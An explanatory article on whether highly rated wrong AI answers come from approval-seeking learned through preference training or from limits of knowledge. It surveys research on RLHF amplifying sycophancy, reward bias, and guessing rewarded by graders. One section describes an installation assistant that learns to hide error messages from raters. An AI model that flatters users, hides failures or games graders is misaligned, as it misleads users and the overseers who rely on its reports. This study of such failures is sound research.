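# Wrong answers that are rated well: approval-seeking or limits of what the model knows?

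## The two readings and what each predicts

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. After this first stage of training, called pretraining, a model is as likely to respond to a question with rambling text that resembles a web page as to answer it. Developers then train the model further to act as an assistant, partly by using people's judgments of its answers. People also judge the finished product when they click a thumbs-up button or pick the better of two answers.

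People sometimes rate wrong answers highly, and there are two common explanations. One is that training on people's judgments has taught models to win approval at the expense of the user's interest. The other is that models do not know enough and the people who judge them cannot tell. What developers should do depends on which explanation is right. More knowledgeable models should reduce the problem if the cause is ignorance, but if the cause is the training signal, more capable models could leave the problem unchanged or make it worse, since they would be better at whatever the signal rewards.

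### Ratings, reward models and preference training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes several ways developers collect judgments. A rater may give a single answer a score from 1 to 5, or a thumbs up or down. More often, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, works this way.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgments to train a model in three steps. First, developers train the assistant model to follow instructions. Next, they gather comparisons and fit a reward model to them. This second model takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how well people would rate the answer. Finally, the assistant model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant model to make high-scoring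 answers more likely. RLHF is the best-known form of preference training, which is any training on people's ratings of answers or choices between them.

The usual reward model rests on a simple formula. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. Developers fit the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. This process doesn't check whether an answer is true, so correctness raises a score only as far as it influenced the raters, and the same applies to a confident tone. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair is often incorrect and merely better than the alternative. The model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

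Besides preference training, modern assistants go through instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on a check of the answer (to a maths problem, say) and not on human preferences. A comparison between a finished assistant and its pretrained model therefore mixes the effects of all these stages.

### Measuring the gap

Studying well-rated wrong answers requires two measurements of the same answers. *Approval* is a rater's judgment, made while reading, that an answer is good or correct. *Correctness* is whether the answer is right by a trusted standard, such as the verdict of experts with no time limit or a full set of tests for a program. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, use both measures and keep them separate from the reward that the training algorithm maximises.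 The *gap* is the approval rate minus the correctness rate.

Let c be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that raters approve, also known as the false positive rate. Then the approval rate is ac + f(1 − c), and subtracting c gives

gap = f(1 − c) − (1 − a)c.

The first term counts wrong answers that raters let through. The second counts right answers that they turned down.

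In an invented example, a model gets half its answers right (c = 0.5), and raters approve 90% of the right answers (a = 0.9) and 45% of the wrong ones (f = 0.45). They approve 67.5% of all answers, but only 50% are correct, so the gap is 17.5 percentage points. If f rises to 0.70 after further training and a stays the same, approval rises to 80% and the gap to 30 points, even though the model still gets only half its answers right.

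The gap alone is a poor guide to how easily errors get past raters, though, and f is a better one. If f is again 0.45 but c rises to 0.8, the gap falls to a single point, because there are fewer wrong answers to approve and more right ones to reject by mistake. Raters still approve 45% of the wrong answers they see.

The value of f can also rise without any wrong answer becoming more persuasive. Suppose half of the wrong answers in the example contain blatant errors and half contain subtle ones, and raters approve 20% of the first group and 70% of the second, so f = 0.45. If the model then learns to answer all the questions in the blatant group correctly and nothing else changes, correctness rises to 75% and f rises to 0.70. Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing the false positive rate only on questions that the model gets wrong both before and after preference training.

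### Why wrong, and why approved?

In the invented example, f rose and c did not. Half of the answers are wrong, perhaps because the questions concern a long story whose plot the model cannot follow. Raters now approve 70% of the wrong answers, perhaps because preference training taught the model to back every answer with a confident paragraph of argument. In that case, the answers are wrong because the model did not know the right ones, and raters approve them because of how training on ratings changed the model's writing. Showing that the model did not know an answer therefore explains why the answer is wrong, but not why raters approved it.

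The *capability reading* explains both the wrong answers and their high ratings without appealing to preference training. On this reading, the model answers wrongly because it lacks the knowledge, skill or information, and raters miss the error. Raters have only a few minutes, the subject may be unfamiliar to them, and checking an answer can take as long as working it out.

The *approval reading* has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, preference training made answers that please raters more common, whether or not they are true. In the strong form, the model has the right answer available but gives a different one because training rewarded approval.

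The weak form does not require the model to know the truth about anything. Suppose a model is unsure which of several answers is right, and words its choice sometimes tentatively and sometimes firmly. If raters prefer firm wording, training makes it more common for true and false answers alike, and f goes up. So someone can hold the weak form and still accept the capability reading's full explanation of why the answer was wrong. The disagreement is about why raters approve the answer as often as they do. The strong form also conflicts with the capability reading about why the answer was wrong, because it holds that the model had the right answer.

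Neither form requires a model that consciously wants approval. The training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so if some of those score well for reasons other than truth, they become more common whether or not the model wants anything.

Both readings could also apply to the same assistant, on different answers. The dispute is then about what share of the well-rated wrong answers fits each reading.

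Much of the research concerns a narrower behaviour, *sycophancy*, which means siding with a user's stated or implied view beyond what the evidence supports. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for it in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a leading question, the response shifts toward that cue, and the shift reduces the response's epistemic integrity, for instance by making it less grounded in fact, less open about uncertainty or silent where a correction was due. A model that changes its answer because the user supplied better evidence meets the first two conditions but not the third, so it is not sycophantic.

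Sycophancy and the approval reading only partly overlap. A polished wrong answer to a question with no cue in it can win approval without sycophancy. Conversely, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, list uncertainty, deference to authority and avoidance of conflict among the possible reasons for agreeing with a user, and object that a single sycophancy score hides which reason is at work. Agreement out of uncertainty is compatible with the capability reading. The overlap is probably largest where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Lambert mentions whether the same person should do both as an open question about data collection.

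### Three ways of not knowing

"The model does not know" can mean that the knowledge is missing, that the prompt lacks information, or that the model has stored the knowledge and fails to retrieve it.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. In their example, the question is "What country does Ali live in?" and the context says that Ali lives in Paris. This is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. A sufficient context can still support a wrong answer, because the information in it may be false. Without the detail about the train, a model that answers "France" is guessing, and a rater who sees only the same prompt cannot catch a wrong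 guess. General knowledge does not resolve the ambiguity, so the model would have to ask for more information or decline to answer.

The line between missing knowledge and failed retrieval is harder to draw. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, illustrate it with the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played and yet fail on the question of which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The fact is on the shelf and the key to it is lost. Their definitions are behavioural:

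- A model *encodes* a fact if it reproduces the fact in at least one setting that resembles the text it learned from, for example when it has to complete the original passage.
- A model *knows* a fact if it answers every one of a set of questions about it correctly. They use four, two in each direction (from Oasis to the club and from the club to Oasis), in different wordings.

A model passes a question when more than half of its gradable responses are correct. A recall failure is a fact that the model encodes but does not know, even when it is allowed to write out intermediate steps before answering.

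Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, similarly distinguish wrong answers where the model does not hold the correct answer in its parameters from wrong answers it gives despite having the required knowledge. The second group includes both lost keys and departures from the truth caused by training for approval, which the two readings treat separately. Lost keys fall under the capability reading, as long as the model missed the fact because of how the question was asked and not because of the appeal of a more pleasing alternative. Showing that the model "had the knowledge" is therefore not enough to establish the strong form.

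### Misaligned or just incompetent?

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced the code-writing model Codex, made an earlier attempt to separate unwillingness from inability. Informally, it calls a system misaligned if the system is "capable" of a task that people want from it but "chooses" not to do it. A system that lacks the ability is "just incompetent". The scare quotes are in the original, and the paper's appendix says it is unclear how far models of this type have intentions. The appendix then replaces the idea of choosing with conditions that an experimenter can check.

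A model counts as capable of a task if we can get it to do the task by *elicitation*, which means using other prompts, further training on far less data than pretraining used, or another technique that brings out latent ability without adding new ability. It also counts as capable if it can do another task that requires the first. The model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it is capable of both outputting A and distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. The paper presents these as sufficient conditions, not a final definition.

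The researchers illustrate the definition with a test in which they put three solved problems into the prompt before a new one. In one version the solutions are correct, and in the other they contain subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, which shows that it was capable of better. A further version of the prompt includes an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code has bugs, and the researchers assume that the model could easily be fine-tuned to detect such an instruction. On that assumption, Codex meets both conditions of the definition and counts as misaligned.

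That verdict is uncertain because it assumes, without measurement, that the model can tell what the user wants. Reading buggy code in the strange prompt might also leave the model truly unable to write good code. The paper says this is unlikely to be a large factor, because bugs of this sort are common in the code that Codex learned from.

More importantly, Codex learned to continue text in the way its training data would, and buggy code tends to continue as buggy code. No rater rewarded it for that, so a model can be misaligned by this definition even when both forms of the approval reading are false of it. The Boardwalk case is also a problem for the definition. A model that names the wrong band, but would have completed the original passage correctly, has the latent ability that the definition requires, and it can plausibly tell that the user wants the right band, so a memory failure would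 count as misalignment.

The strong form needs a stricter definition of "has the right answer available" and a stricter causal condition. A workable substitute for the phrase is the model's *measured belief*, which is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt favours another. This working definition makes no claim about minds. The causal condition is that training for approval moved the model from that answer to the one it gave.

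### Observations that could tell the readings apart

The most direct comparison is to ask a model the same questions before and after preference training. That training cannot have caused a gap that already existed. If the false positive rate rises afterwards, that favours the weak form, provided that the training had no other important effect, though it may have had. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes one such effect, a capability confound. Fine-tuning can leave a model less able to recall a fact or resist a misleading user, which raises its rate of bad answers without changing its disposition. The paper's matched control is a second model that goes through the same training set-up with different example answers, and so should lose a similar amount of ability. For preference training, the natural control would be a model trained for just as long on a reward that tracks correctness.

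Another approach is to ask the question again without the user's opinion. If the strong form is true, the model should then give the right answer. But if raters generally like a popular misconception, the model may still repeat it to please them, even when the prompt contains no opinion. A right answer wouldn't prove the strong form either, since a model that was unsure may have treated the user's opinion as evidence, which is sometimes reasonable.

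*Answer entropy* measures a model's uncertainty by how widely its repeated answers to one question are spread, and is zero when it always gives the same answer. If models side with users mainly where entropy is high, ignorance explains much of this behavior, but it does not explain cases where the model answers consistently and correctly when asked neutrally.

Low entropy alone does little to show which reading is right. *HACK* (2025) sorts wrong answers by whether the model has the knowledge and whether it is certain, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) covers the case where a model knows the correct answer but still gives a wrong one with high certainty. Neither definition involves raters. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits failures into bias, where the model errs in the same way each time, and variance, where its errors differ, and likens bias to misalignment and variance to industrial accidents.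 That comparison can mislead here, because a model that learned a false statement from its training text would also repeat it every time.

Finally, the two readings predict different trends as models improve. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* expects misalignment to get worse with capability, and warns that a highly capable model trained on user approval might write code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful. On the capability reading, errors on a fixed set of questions should go away as models learn more. These trends are hard to compare in daily use because people give better models harder work, which they are less able to check. The gap between ratings and accuracy could therefore stay constant even while models improve steadily on any fixed task. Also, if larger models store more facts without getting equally better at retrieving them,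 a growing share of their remaining errors will be failures to retrieve a stored fact. Changing the prompt will then fix more of the remaining errors, regardless of how ratings affected the model.

With these complications in mind, the predictions are as follows.

| Observation | Capability reading | Approval reading, weak form | Approval reading, strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap before preference training | Already there wherever raters miss errors | May be there; the claim concerns what training adds | May be there through ignorance; departures from a known answer for the sake of approval are absent |
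| The change after preference training, on the same questions | f on questions wrong both times stays about the same; the gap changes mainly because correctness does | Approval rises by more than correctness, and f rises; correctness may go either way | The model gets questions wrong that it could answer before, where the pleasing answer differs from the true one |
| The answer under a neutral prompt | Still wrong, or inconsistent | No firm prediction; the model may never have had the right answer | Right and consistent, if the pull toward the other answer came from the prompt |
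| Dependence on uncertainty | Errors and agreement with the user cluster where answer entropy is high | They may cluster there too, but preference training raises the rate of pleasing answers at the same entropy | They persist where the neutral answer is right and entropy is low |
| The trend as models improve | Well-rated errors become rarer on fixed tasks and move to harder ones | f stays high or rises on the errors that remain, for as long as ratings steer training and raters can miss errors | Departures persist on questions that the model can answer, and make up a growing share of its errors |

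## Theory: when training on ratings favours pleasing answers over true ones

According to the weak form of the approval reading, preference training makes pleasing answers more common whether or not they are true. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this should happen in an idealised version of RLHF. It covers one kind of pleasing answer, agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Its definition of sycophancy excludes errors that a model would make without any such cue, so the paper does not set out to explain errors due to ignorance alone. Ignorance still matters to the result, because the effect of training depends on how firmly the model corrected the user beforehand.

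### How training reweights a model's answers

The reinforcement learning step of RLHF usually has a two-part objective. The training algorithm looks for a model that earns high scores from the reward model, and it subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, which here means the assistant as it was before this step:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the base model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. A larger β makes the penalty smaller, so training can move the model further to increase reward.

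For each prompt, the model that does best on this objective has a simple form:

new probability of an answer = base probability × exp(βr) / Z.

Here r is the answer's reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This ideal training multiplies the base model's probability of giving each answer by exp(βr), which grows with the reward. An answer that the base model never gives still has a probability of zero after training.

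Now take any behaviour, and let g be 1 for answers that show it and 0 for the rest. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the frequency of the behaviour by

Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance across the base model's answers to the prompt. It is positive when answers with the behaviour tend to carry larger weights than answers without it, so the behaviour grows exactly when it covaries with the weight. This holds for any behaviour, not only agreement, which means that the result covers the weak form in general.

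The two-answer case is easier to work with. Suppose that the base model agrees with the user's false belief with probability p and corrects it with probability 1 − p. Let m₁ be the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ the average weight of the correcting ones. Then

change in the probability of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, with Z = pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀.

Training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by w = m₁/m₀, so only this ratio matters. With p = 0.30 and w = 2, the odds rise from 0.30/0.70 to 0.60/0.70, which raises the probability of agreeing from 0.30 to about 0.46. The table gives the probability of agreeing after training for some other cases.

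| Probability of agreeing before training | Weight 2 to 1 | Weight 10 to 1 | Weight 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Shapira and colleagues point out that when the base model is confident regardless of what the user thinks, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero, which "effectively eliminates the amplification effect". That is right for moderate pressure. When m₁ is twice m₀, a model that agreed 2% of the time now agrees 4% of the time, and few users would notice. But under strong pressure the other factor, (m₁ − m₀)/Z, can be large. When m₁ is 100 times m₀ and p = 0.02, it is about 33. Multiplied by a p(1 − p) of 0.0196, that raises the rate of agreement by 65 percentage points.

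If all the agreeing answers have one score and all the correcting answers another, then w = exp(β × score difference), so doubling β squares the ratio. β times the difference must be 0.69 for a ratio of 2 and 4.6 for a ratio of 100, so reaching 100 to 1 takes less than seven times as much pressure as reaching 2 to 1.

In the row for p = 0.30, both readings can be right about the same prompt. A model that is unsure of the facts might side with the user 30% of the time, and training at 2 to 1 adds another 16 points. Better knowledge would lower the 30% and also shrink what training can add, while an unbiased reward would remove only the 16 points. The case that goes from 0.02 to 0.67 looks much more like the strong form, because the model almost always corrected the user before training and mostly agrees afterwards, and the reweighting did not remove its knowledge of the right answer.

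p is the chance that the model agrees when the user's opinion is in the prompt, so it doesn't directly measure ignorance. A model might answer the neutral question correctly every time and still have p = 0.30, because it treats the user's remark as evidence or because agreeable replies were common in the text it learned from.

According to the formula, training under moderate pressure adds the most agreement where p is in the middle of its range, so agreement produced by training should be most common on questions where the model is uncertain. Agreement caused by ignorance should be most common on the same questions, so finding this pattern does not rule out either explanation.

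Because m₁ and m₀ are averages of exponentials, a few very high scores can dominate them when β is large. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while most correcting answers score 0 and a few score much higher. If those few make up 5% of correcting answers and score 3, then at β = 1 the agreeing answers have the larger average weight (2.7 against 2.0), and agreement grows. At β = 2 the correcting answers have the larger average weight (21 against 7.4), and agreement shrinks. The reverse could also happen, with a few very high-scoring agreeing answers increasing agreement only when β is large. A comparison of average scores therefore reliably predicts the direction of change only for small β.

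### How rater bias gets into the reward

Reweighting can amplify a reward's bias toward pleasing answers over true ones, but it cannot create that bias. In preference training, the bias has to come from the comparisons raters made or from how the reward model learned from them.

Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, show whether agreement should outscore correction. Comparing two agreeing answers gives information only about qualities such as style or detail. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues define the bias on a prompt as the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over its mixed pairs. If raters' choices follow the reward model's formula exactly, and the model learns from unlimited comparisons, this bias equals the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of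 the correcting ones.

If raters prefer the agreeing answer two times in three on every mixed pair, the bias is ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 1, this produces the 2 to 1 weighting in the table. With β = 6.6, the same raters produce a weighting of about 100 to 1. Even a mild preference for agreement can therefore create strong pressure toward it when training optimizes hard for ratings (high β).

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average score. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all mixed comparisons, but their average score is about 0.09 lower than that of corrections, because a heavy defeat moves the score much more than a narrow win. When people's choices do not fit the formula, the win rate is an even less reliable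 guide to the average score, and the theory guarantees a tilt toward agreement only if the bias exceeds a bound that depends on the average fitting error.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may like an answer that feels supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even when the rater knows the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's misconception and prefer the answer that matches it. In the second case, the rater is trying to reward truth and fails. Under the capability reading, this kind of failure explains why people approve wrong answers, and here it also affects how the model is trained. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that if shared misconceptions matter a lot, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

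They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement. On false-belief prompts, developers would subtract a penalty of ln(w)/β from the reward of each agreeing answer when w is above 1. This would return the odds of agreement to their level in the base model, so any agreement the base model already showed would remain. Comparing training with and without the penalty would in principle separate the agreement that the reward added from the agreement that was already there. In practice, the penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect one may learn to agree in ways it misses.

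### Measuring the tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour agreement, using questions from SycophancyEval, a public collection of test prompts built partly on general-knowledge quizzes. Some prompts contain a suggestion such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. They collected 128 answers to each prompt, instructing the answering model to support the user in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all the answers.

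Agreement had a higher average score than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward favoured correction on most prompts, so training on it should make the model less sycophantic on those. The overall effect depends on the mix of prompts and on how strongly the reward favours agreement or correction on each.

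The second test used best-of-N selection, in which a model produces N answers to a prompt and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. This doesn't change the model's weights, but N plays a similar role to β. In the extreme case where every agreeing answer outscores every correction, an agreeing answer is selected whenever the N answers include at least one. A model that agrees 2% of the time would then return an agreeing answer 28% of the time with N = 16 and 73% with N = 64. In the test, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of the same model that had gone through RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version before it, but this comparison lacked some of the controls it needed.

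The best-of-N result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts into two groups and picked the answers, so one would expect the two to match. The result does show that a tilt measured on answers written to instructions carries over to answers that another model gives without such instructions. It doesn't show where the tilt came from, because nobody measured the raters' own bias on these prompts. The tilt could instead come from gaps in the reward model's knowledge. A small reward model may not have learned that muscle cannot turn into fat, which is one of the facts at issue in the prompts, and may then score the two answers by tone.

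Part of the measured preference may also be for an encouraging style, because the two sets of answers came from different instructions and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. The prompts have a user's belief planted in them, and not all of these beliefs are clearly false. One example in the paper asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. The 30–40% figure therefore does not estimate how often agreement is rewarded in ordinary conversations. Developers also often use larger, proprietary reward models, for which the share could be quite different.

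The theory is idealised, mainly in assuming unlimited comparisons and a training algorithm that reaches the exact optimum. Real training has neither, and a model may also learn to exploit flaws in the reward model that have nothing to do with raters. The argument shows only that if the reward favours agreement on a prompt, stronger training on that reward will, at least at first, produce more agreement on that prompt.

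### Raters who see only part of the situation

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related conclusion for raters who do not favour answers that agree with them. These raters want the right things but see too little of what the AI does. For example, a user can click thumbs up or thumbs down on a ChatGPT answer without seeing the web pages ChatGPT consulted.

In their model, an AI system does something, and the rater sees only a record of it, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer whichever of two records suggests the better outcome. An ordinary reward model fitted to these choices learns how good things *look* to the rater, and training then maximises that. Two kinds of bad behaviour can result:

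- *Deceptive inflation* means that, compared with a truly optimal system, the trained system looks better on average and leads the rater to overestimate it by more.
- *Overjustification* means that the trained system leads the rater to underestimate it by less, but does a worse job overall. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

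They prove that a system that looks best but is not must show at least one of the two when compared with a truly optimal system that does not also look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software on a user's computer and can suppress error messages by adding a short instruction to its command. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, and that not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it did not try, and so rates the silent log at −0.6. The rater therefore scores the hidden failure 4.4 points above the visible one, although it is a point worse, and training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. Honest logging would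 score better only if the rater put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6.

Lang and colleagues ran small simulations of this example and of one about needlessly long logs. The learned behaviour switched from one action to another almost exactly where the calculation predicted. These were toy problems with a simulated rater, so they confirm the mathematics but give little evidence of how common the behaviour is in real assistants.

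On the capability reading, raters approve wrong answers because they miss the errors. If developers then train on those approvals, the training encourages more errors of the kind raters miss. Missed errors are therefore enough to create pressure toward pleasing answers, even without flattery. This means the weak form of the approval reading can follow from one half of the capability reading, the claim that raters miss errors.

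The result supports the strong form less than the word "deceptive" suggests. Lang and colleagues use the word for the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than truth, and their formal definition does not include intent. In the installation example, the assistant adds the suppressing instruction before the command runs, so it has no information yet about whether there will be an error to hide. It has learned a habit that improves its ratings when an error does occur.

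The model also fits some wrong answers better than others. It assumes that the record depends on what happened, and leaves out the possibility of the system telling the rater something false. It fits fairly well when a coding assistant's program fails where the rater never looks, but less well when a chatbot states a wrong date, since the rater then sees the whole answer and lacks only the knowledge to check it.

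Lang and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell the training algorithm what raters can and cannot see, using four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong behaviour. Training that took the rater's exact beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three of the cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Even a perfect account of the rater's beliefs can be insufficient to determine what the rater wants. For example, if a successful installation looks the same with and without the suppressing instruction, no number of ratings can show how the rater values the two separately. If the rater were ideally rational and knew exactly how the system tends to behave, which is unrealistic, how good the behaviour looks would on average match how good it is, because the rater could discount a silent log by the right amount.

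### Confident errors with no rater involved

Both of these arguments depend on raters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain confident wrong answers without relying on raters. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

The first part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pretraining and holds even if the training text contains no errors. Suppose someone uses a pretrained model to sort statements into true and false, counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Half the statements are true and half are random false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model generates false statements at a rate at least about twice its error rate on this sorting task, with two correction terms. One is small when there are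 many more false statements than true ones, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The other is small when the model is well calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to produce such calibration.

A model can learn to tell well-spelled text from misspelled text because spelling follows patterns, so it will rarely misspell. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess a birthday it has not seen. One can estimate how often this will happen by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. This works because the share of things seen once in a sample is a good estimate of how likely the next draw is to be new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

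The birthday bound comes from an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in this framework is any statement that belongs to the distribution of training documents. By that standard, a model that repeats a popular myth from its training text makes no error. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that all the training text is valid, and they treated learned myths as a separate cause of error. These myths matter here because a rater who believes one will approve an answer that repeats it.

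Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors survive later training, when a model could learn to say "I don't know", because developers try to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

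Kalai and colleagues prove their claim about pretraining, but their argument about tests rests partly on an assumption about how developers respond to scores. They did not train the same model under two grading rules to see whether the guessing went away. They also note that earlier work found that RLHF reduced some false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, lists RLHF among the effective remedies. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' result, since the reward favoured correction on most of their prompts.

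A confident wrong answer is therefore not by itself evidence of approval-seeking. A model can pick up the error in pretraining and learn the confidence from an automatic grader. Confidence learned this way fits neither explanation well. A model that guesses because tests reward guessing has learned to do something other than serve the user, as in the approval-seeking explanation, but it did not learn this from human approval, so better raters would not fix it.

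Human raters could produce the same incentive, and probably a stronger one. The raters in the earlier invented example approve 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. If they never approve "I don't know", a random guess at a birthday has about a 45% chance of approval, compared with a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point on an all-or-nothing test. A model with no idea of the answer would do better by admitting it only if the raters approved "I don't know" more often than they approved wrong answers.

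The statistical argument does not explain why errors lean in a particular direction. A model that does not know a birthday should scatter its guesses across the calendar, as DeepSeek-V3 did. If a user mentions that the date might be 7 March and the guesses then cluster on 7 March, missing knowledge alone cannot explain the clustering. The model may be treating the remark as evidence, or it may have picked up a habit of agreeing from its pretraining text, or learned from raters that agreement earns higher ratings.

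## Comparing models before and after training on ratings

If raters miss errors, as the capability reading holds, they should approve many wrong answers even from models that nobody has trained on ratings. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using tens of thousands of its answers that other people had collected or posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The workers judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

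Automatic tests gave different results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics in Wikipedia, ChatGPT got 31% right. After imitation training, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 17% to 10%. The researchers attributed such drops to a mismatch between the conversational training data and the tests, so the models may not have forgotten anything, but they still hadn't caught up with ChatGPT.

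The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the share of their answers containing a list rose from 13% before imitation training to 81% after the most training. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model answers a technical question about machine learning with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT does, but the content is completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers without expertise or much time miss such errors because the answers sound confident and are clearly structured.

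More imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings and did not improve accuracy, while larger starting models did better on both. This fits the explanation that the wrong answers come from limits in what the model knows, in which case the remedy would be better-informed models.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the two readings. The imitation models had no preference training, but they copied ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so some of the style that the crowd workers preferred may still come from ratings. The experiment also doesn't measure the gap as defined earlier, because the crowd workers picked the better of two answers without judging whether either was correct, and the accuracy figures come from a different set of questions.

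Imitation can also create confident errors. If ChatGPT's answer contains a fact that the smaller model has not learned, training the smaller model to reproduce that answer teaches it to state things it has no basis for. Gudibande and colleagues mention this risk, which others had raised before them. A model can learn to guess confidently this way even if no rater or test rewards guessing.

### Assertive wording

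*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects how many errors raters notice by adding a hidden instruction to the prompt. One instruction told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, and another told it to sound cautious and uncertain. One group of crowd workers then scored the answers for quality from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the answers actually contained, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

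The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, missing more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers counted fewer errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less. The crowd workers thought the cautious answers contained more errors. These figures leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% of answers to 24%. If people approve answers in which they see no error, an assertive tone will raise f, the share of wrong answers they approve, and a cautious tone will lower a, the share of right answers they approve.

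An attention check in the same study showed another kind of rater error. The researchers sometimes paired an answer with a prompt it did not belong to. The crowd workers rightly marked the answer as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it, even though the instructions told them to ignore the prompt when judging facts. Their general impression of the answer seems to have affected how they judged its details.

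Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. This could be because assertive wording raised the scores or because better answers also sound more assertive. If the wording raised the scores, preference training on them would make the assistant more assertive.

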